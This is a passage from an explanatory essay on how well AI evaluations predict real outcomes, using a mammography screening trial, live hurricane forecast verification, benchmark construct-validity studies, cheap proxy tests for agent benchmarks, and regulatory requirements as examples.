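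There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI narrowly passed the limit set in advance. If the limit had been set afterwards, critics could have chosen 1.15 and called the same result a failure. The interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

AI did significantly raise sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. Sensitivity is calculated as

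sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Calculated from the published figures, the number of cancers found by screening was about 338 with AI and 262 without. AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have surfaced after the two years of follow-up, and some might never have caused harm. The figures don't show how many were of each kind, so even sensitivity is an imperfect proxy for the benefit to patients.

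The trial is still strong evidence for the system because it tested the software with the radiologists who would use it, on ordinary patients. A test on stored images would have required an assumption about how radiologists respond to the software's marks.

### Live hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasters can run this kind of check all the time, because they learn within days whether each forecast was right. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each storm, with positions up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare the forecasts with their best reconstruction of each storm's path. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, set out the rules. If forecasters issue a special update between regular forecasts, the original still counts. Models are compared only on cases that all of them forecast. The staff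 also calculate

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

where the baseline is a simple model that uses past storms and the current storm's motion but no information about the present atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 48-hour forecasts were off by 53.4 nautical miles on average and had a skill of 72%, which implies that the baseline was off by about 191. An easy season shrinks both errors, so forecasters get less credit for storms that anyone could have predicted.

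An AI model from Google DeepMind has done well under these rules. The company's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024 were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Tests on past storms are fair only if the model hasn't trained on those storms. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, lists versions of the model trained on data up to different years, so researchers can test each on a later season.

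Live forecasting is a harder test. A referee of Alet's *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), the paper on the model, had independently checked the model's live forecasts and called them "significantly harder than standard ML evaluation", but found that it still predicted storms' strength better than existing models. In 2025, according to Cangialosi and colleagues, its forecasts of storms' paths were slightly better than the official ones up to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and better from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. Its lead grew in 2026, when its five-day forecasts up to 6 September beat the official ones by as much as 30%, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

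Average error doesn't measure how erratically a forecast changes from one run to the next, which also matters to users. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average error, but its predicted path jumped back and forth between runs. The official forecast moved steadily east, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to order an evacuation. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast had also settled on the right path sooner. The NHC now measures both the accuracy of forecasts and how much they change from one to the next.

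The referee pointed out that the rule about comparing the same cases favours cautious models, which may miss many storms but do very well on the few they predict, and asked for each model's hit rate.

A forecasting model that does well on one measure may not do well on another, even for the same storms. Local 10 reports that in 2025 an AI model from the European weather centre predicted storm paths about as well as DeepMind's model, but was worse at predicting storm strength than a simple estimate based on past storms.

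The screening software and the hurricane model are specialized systems, so they are much easier to check than a chatbot. Each has one job, and it eventually becomes clear where the storm went or whether a woman developed cancer. Each also has many cases to test on, an established method to compare with, and an institution that already records the outcomes. The chatbot advising the tenant has almost none of this. Nobody routinely finds out whether its advice was good, and no two cases are quite alike.

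Specialized systems can fail these checks. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had done well in its developer's validation, but in use it missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Researchers could discover this because hospitals record who develops sepsis.

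### Do tests of the same ability agree?

Without results from real use, researchers can at least compare tests with each other. If two tests measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Scores on the two tests should also correlate more with each other than with scores on a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity. If all three correlate at 0.9, the scores give no reason to think that the mathematics tests measure anything specifically mathematical.

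In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied these ideas to 4,395 openly available models and 19 types of task from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Roughly as one would hope, two tasks that involve looking up facts about listed objects correlated at 0.93, while a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at only 0.11.

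Larger models do better at almost everything, so a proxy task can correlate with real performance across models of different sizes without being a good test of it. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren of all ages because older children have bigger feet and read better. When Kearns removed the effect of model size, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

Kearns then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain many scores. In its simplest form,

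score on a task = sum over abilities of (importance of the ability for the task × the model's level of that ability) + error

In the standard version, one ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns argues that this ability was mostly a stand-in for model size. When a new version included size separately, three main abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The tasks most closely linked to them involved simple counting and lookup, common-sense judgment, and keeping track of many steps.

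Kearns credits this improvement to including size, but most of it seems to come from letting scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. A version in the thesis that used the curve but left size out found nearly the same three abilities, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The new method also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

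Agreement between tests can't replace a field trial, because tests can share a flaw. All 19 tasks were multiple-choice, and Kearns acknowledges that they don't much resemble real situations. If the energy company had bought two tests in which simulated customers always mention a house move, the two would have agreed closely and both would have been wrong. Disagreement is more informative, because if two tests that supposedly measure the same ability rank models very differently, at least one of them measures it poorly.

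### Predicting expensive tests from cheap ones

A test can also predict well without measuring the right ability. For example, *PACE* estimates scores on expensive agent benchmarks from answers to cheap questions. It collected 14 models' answers to a large pool of these questions. For each agent benchmark, it chose 100 questions, favouring those on which better agents tended to do better, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its answers.

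To test the method, they left out each of the 14 models in turn, used the other 13 to choose the questions and fit the formula, and then predicted the score of the model they had left out.

| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with web browsing) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing code) | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
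| SWE-bench Multimodal (fixing code, with images) | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests for code) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |

The predictions cost about a hundredth as much as equally good ones made by running part of the agent benchmark. This could save a developer a lot of money when comparing dozens of early versions of a model.

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but ranks the models least accurately, which can happen when models have similar scores. The sample of 14 models is also very small, so a rank correlation of 0.67 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

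Of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 65 tested visual understanding, even though SWE-bench Verified contains no images. The developers say these questions separated the leading models best, whereas most of the models could already answer the ordinary programming questions. The prediction therefore relies on an association between visual and programming ability in these models. If a company improved only its model's handling of images, the predicted programming score could rise while the real one stayed the same. The developers warn that errors may grow for models unlike the original 14, and they recommend updating the question set regularly.

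A more basic limit is that the method predicts a score on another benchmark, not success in real work, and METR's study showed how far SWE-bench Verified scores can be from maintainers' verdicts. Two good links don't necessarily make a good chain. If A is the cheap test, B the benchmark and C the real work, the correlation r between A and C can lie anywhere in the range

r(A, B) × r(B, C) ± √[(1 − r(A, B)²) × (1 − r(B, C)²)]

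Benchmark scores predicted from the proxy questions had an average Pearson correlation of 0.74 with the actual scores. If the actual scores correlated at 0.7 with performance on real work, the correlation between the predicted scores and real work could be anything from 0.04 to almost 1.

### Proposals and official requirements

Mondal and Bhardwaj want developers to measure how much a system helps people, as well as how good its output is. They base their argument on 28 cases in education, healthcare, software and law, which they sort into three kinds of failure. In "proxy displacement", a convenient measure replaces the real goal, as when a health programme used patients' past costs to judge how much care they needed. In "temporal collapse", people mistake a short-term gain for a lasting one. For example, a student might finish more exercises with AI but be unable to do them alone a month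 later. In "distributional concealment", a good average hides bad results for some groups.

Their remedy has four stages. Evaluators identify the people affected and their goals, choose measures of those goals, predict how the system might change people's abilities, and then follow people over time, reporting results separately for each group. They define the benefit of a system as

utility = ability after using the system − ability before

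Evaluators can also compare a person's performance with the system to what that person could do without help at the same moment. This comparison shows how useful the system is as an assistant, while a comparison with the person's earlier performance shows whether they have gained or lost skill. A developer would register the whole plan before deployment, which would make it hard to switch to a more flattering measure later. Evaluators could then use simulated users and cheaper measures for some of the testing, but only after checking them against results from real users.

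The plan is sensible, and the energy company's check follows much of it, but Mondal and Bhardwaj haven't tested it. Their main example, a company introducing a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers, is hypothetical, and so are the benefits to senior engineers and the harm to juniors. Their 28 cases illustrate how evaluation fails, so they can't show how often a good benchmark score misleads. The mammography and hurricane results suggest that a good score doesn't always mislead.

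Governments have begun to attach legal consequences to test results. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which Kearns quotes, classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators may judge partly by benchmarks. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for developers of the most capable models to run reproducible evaluations with both internal validity (the test is sound on its own terms) and external validity.

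The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends measuring performance in conditions similar to those of real use and documenting how far the results generalize. The framework sets no minimum for how well a test must predict real outcomes, so a developer could probably satisfy it with a careful argument instead of a field trial.

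### The costs of field trials

Field trials can take longer than a model stays current. The mammography trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021, finished follow-up in December 2025, and reported its main result the next month. That delay is tolerable for screening software that hospitals may use for years. Even the much shorter trial of medical chatbots tested models that were out of date by the time the results were reported.

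Real events are also hard to repeat. The NHC issued only 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, and nobody can rerun the season with a different model guiding the forecasts. Developers will therefore keep using benchmarks for everyday comparisons.

Trials can harm the people in them. In the energy company's trial, the model left 58 customers with unsolved problems, and staff left 44. A safer option is to have the model draft replies that nobody sends while staff answer customers as usual. The company can then check the drafts for mistakes, but it won't learn how customers would have responded. Staff could also approve each draft before sending it. That protects customers, but it measures the model and staff together, which is the right measure only if staff will keep approving drafts after the trial.

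Mondal and Bhardwaj respond to the objection about cost by arguing that people should compare the price of a trial with the harm it prevents. This is convincing for a hospital model that misses two thirds of sepsis cases, but less so for a model that suggests recipes, where a bad answer does little harm and the user notices it when eating the meal.

A trial can remain partly useful after the model it tested is replaced. If the energy company's revised test correctly predicts how five successive models do with real customers, the company has some reason to trust the test for the sixth. It has less reason if the sixth works very differently, for example by phoning customers instead of writing to them. The company can check whether the test still predicts well by continuing to send a small random sample of conversations to auditors after each update, much as the NHC scores its forecasts again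 every season.
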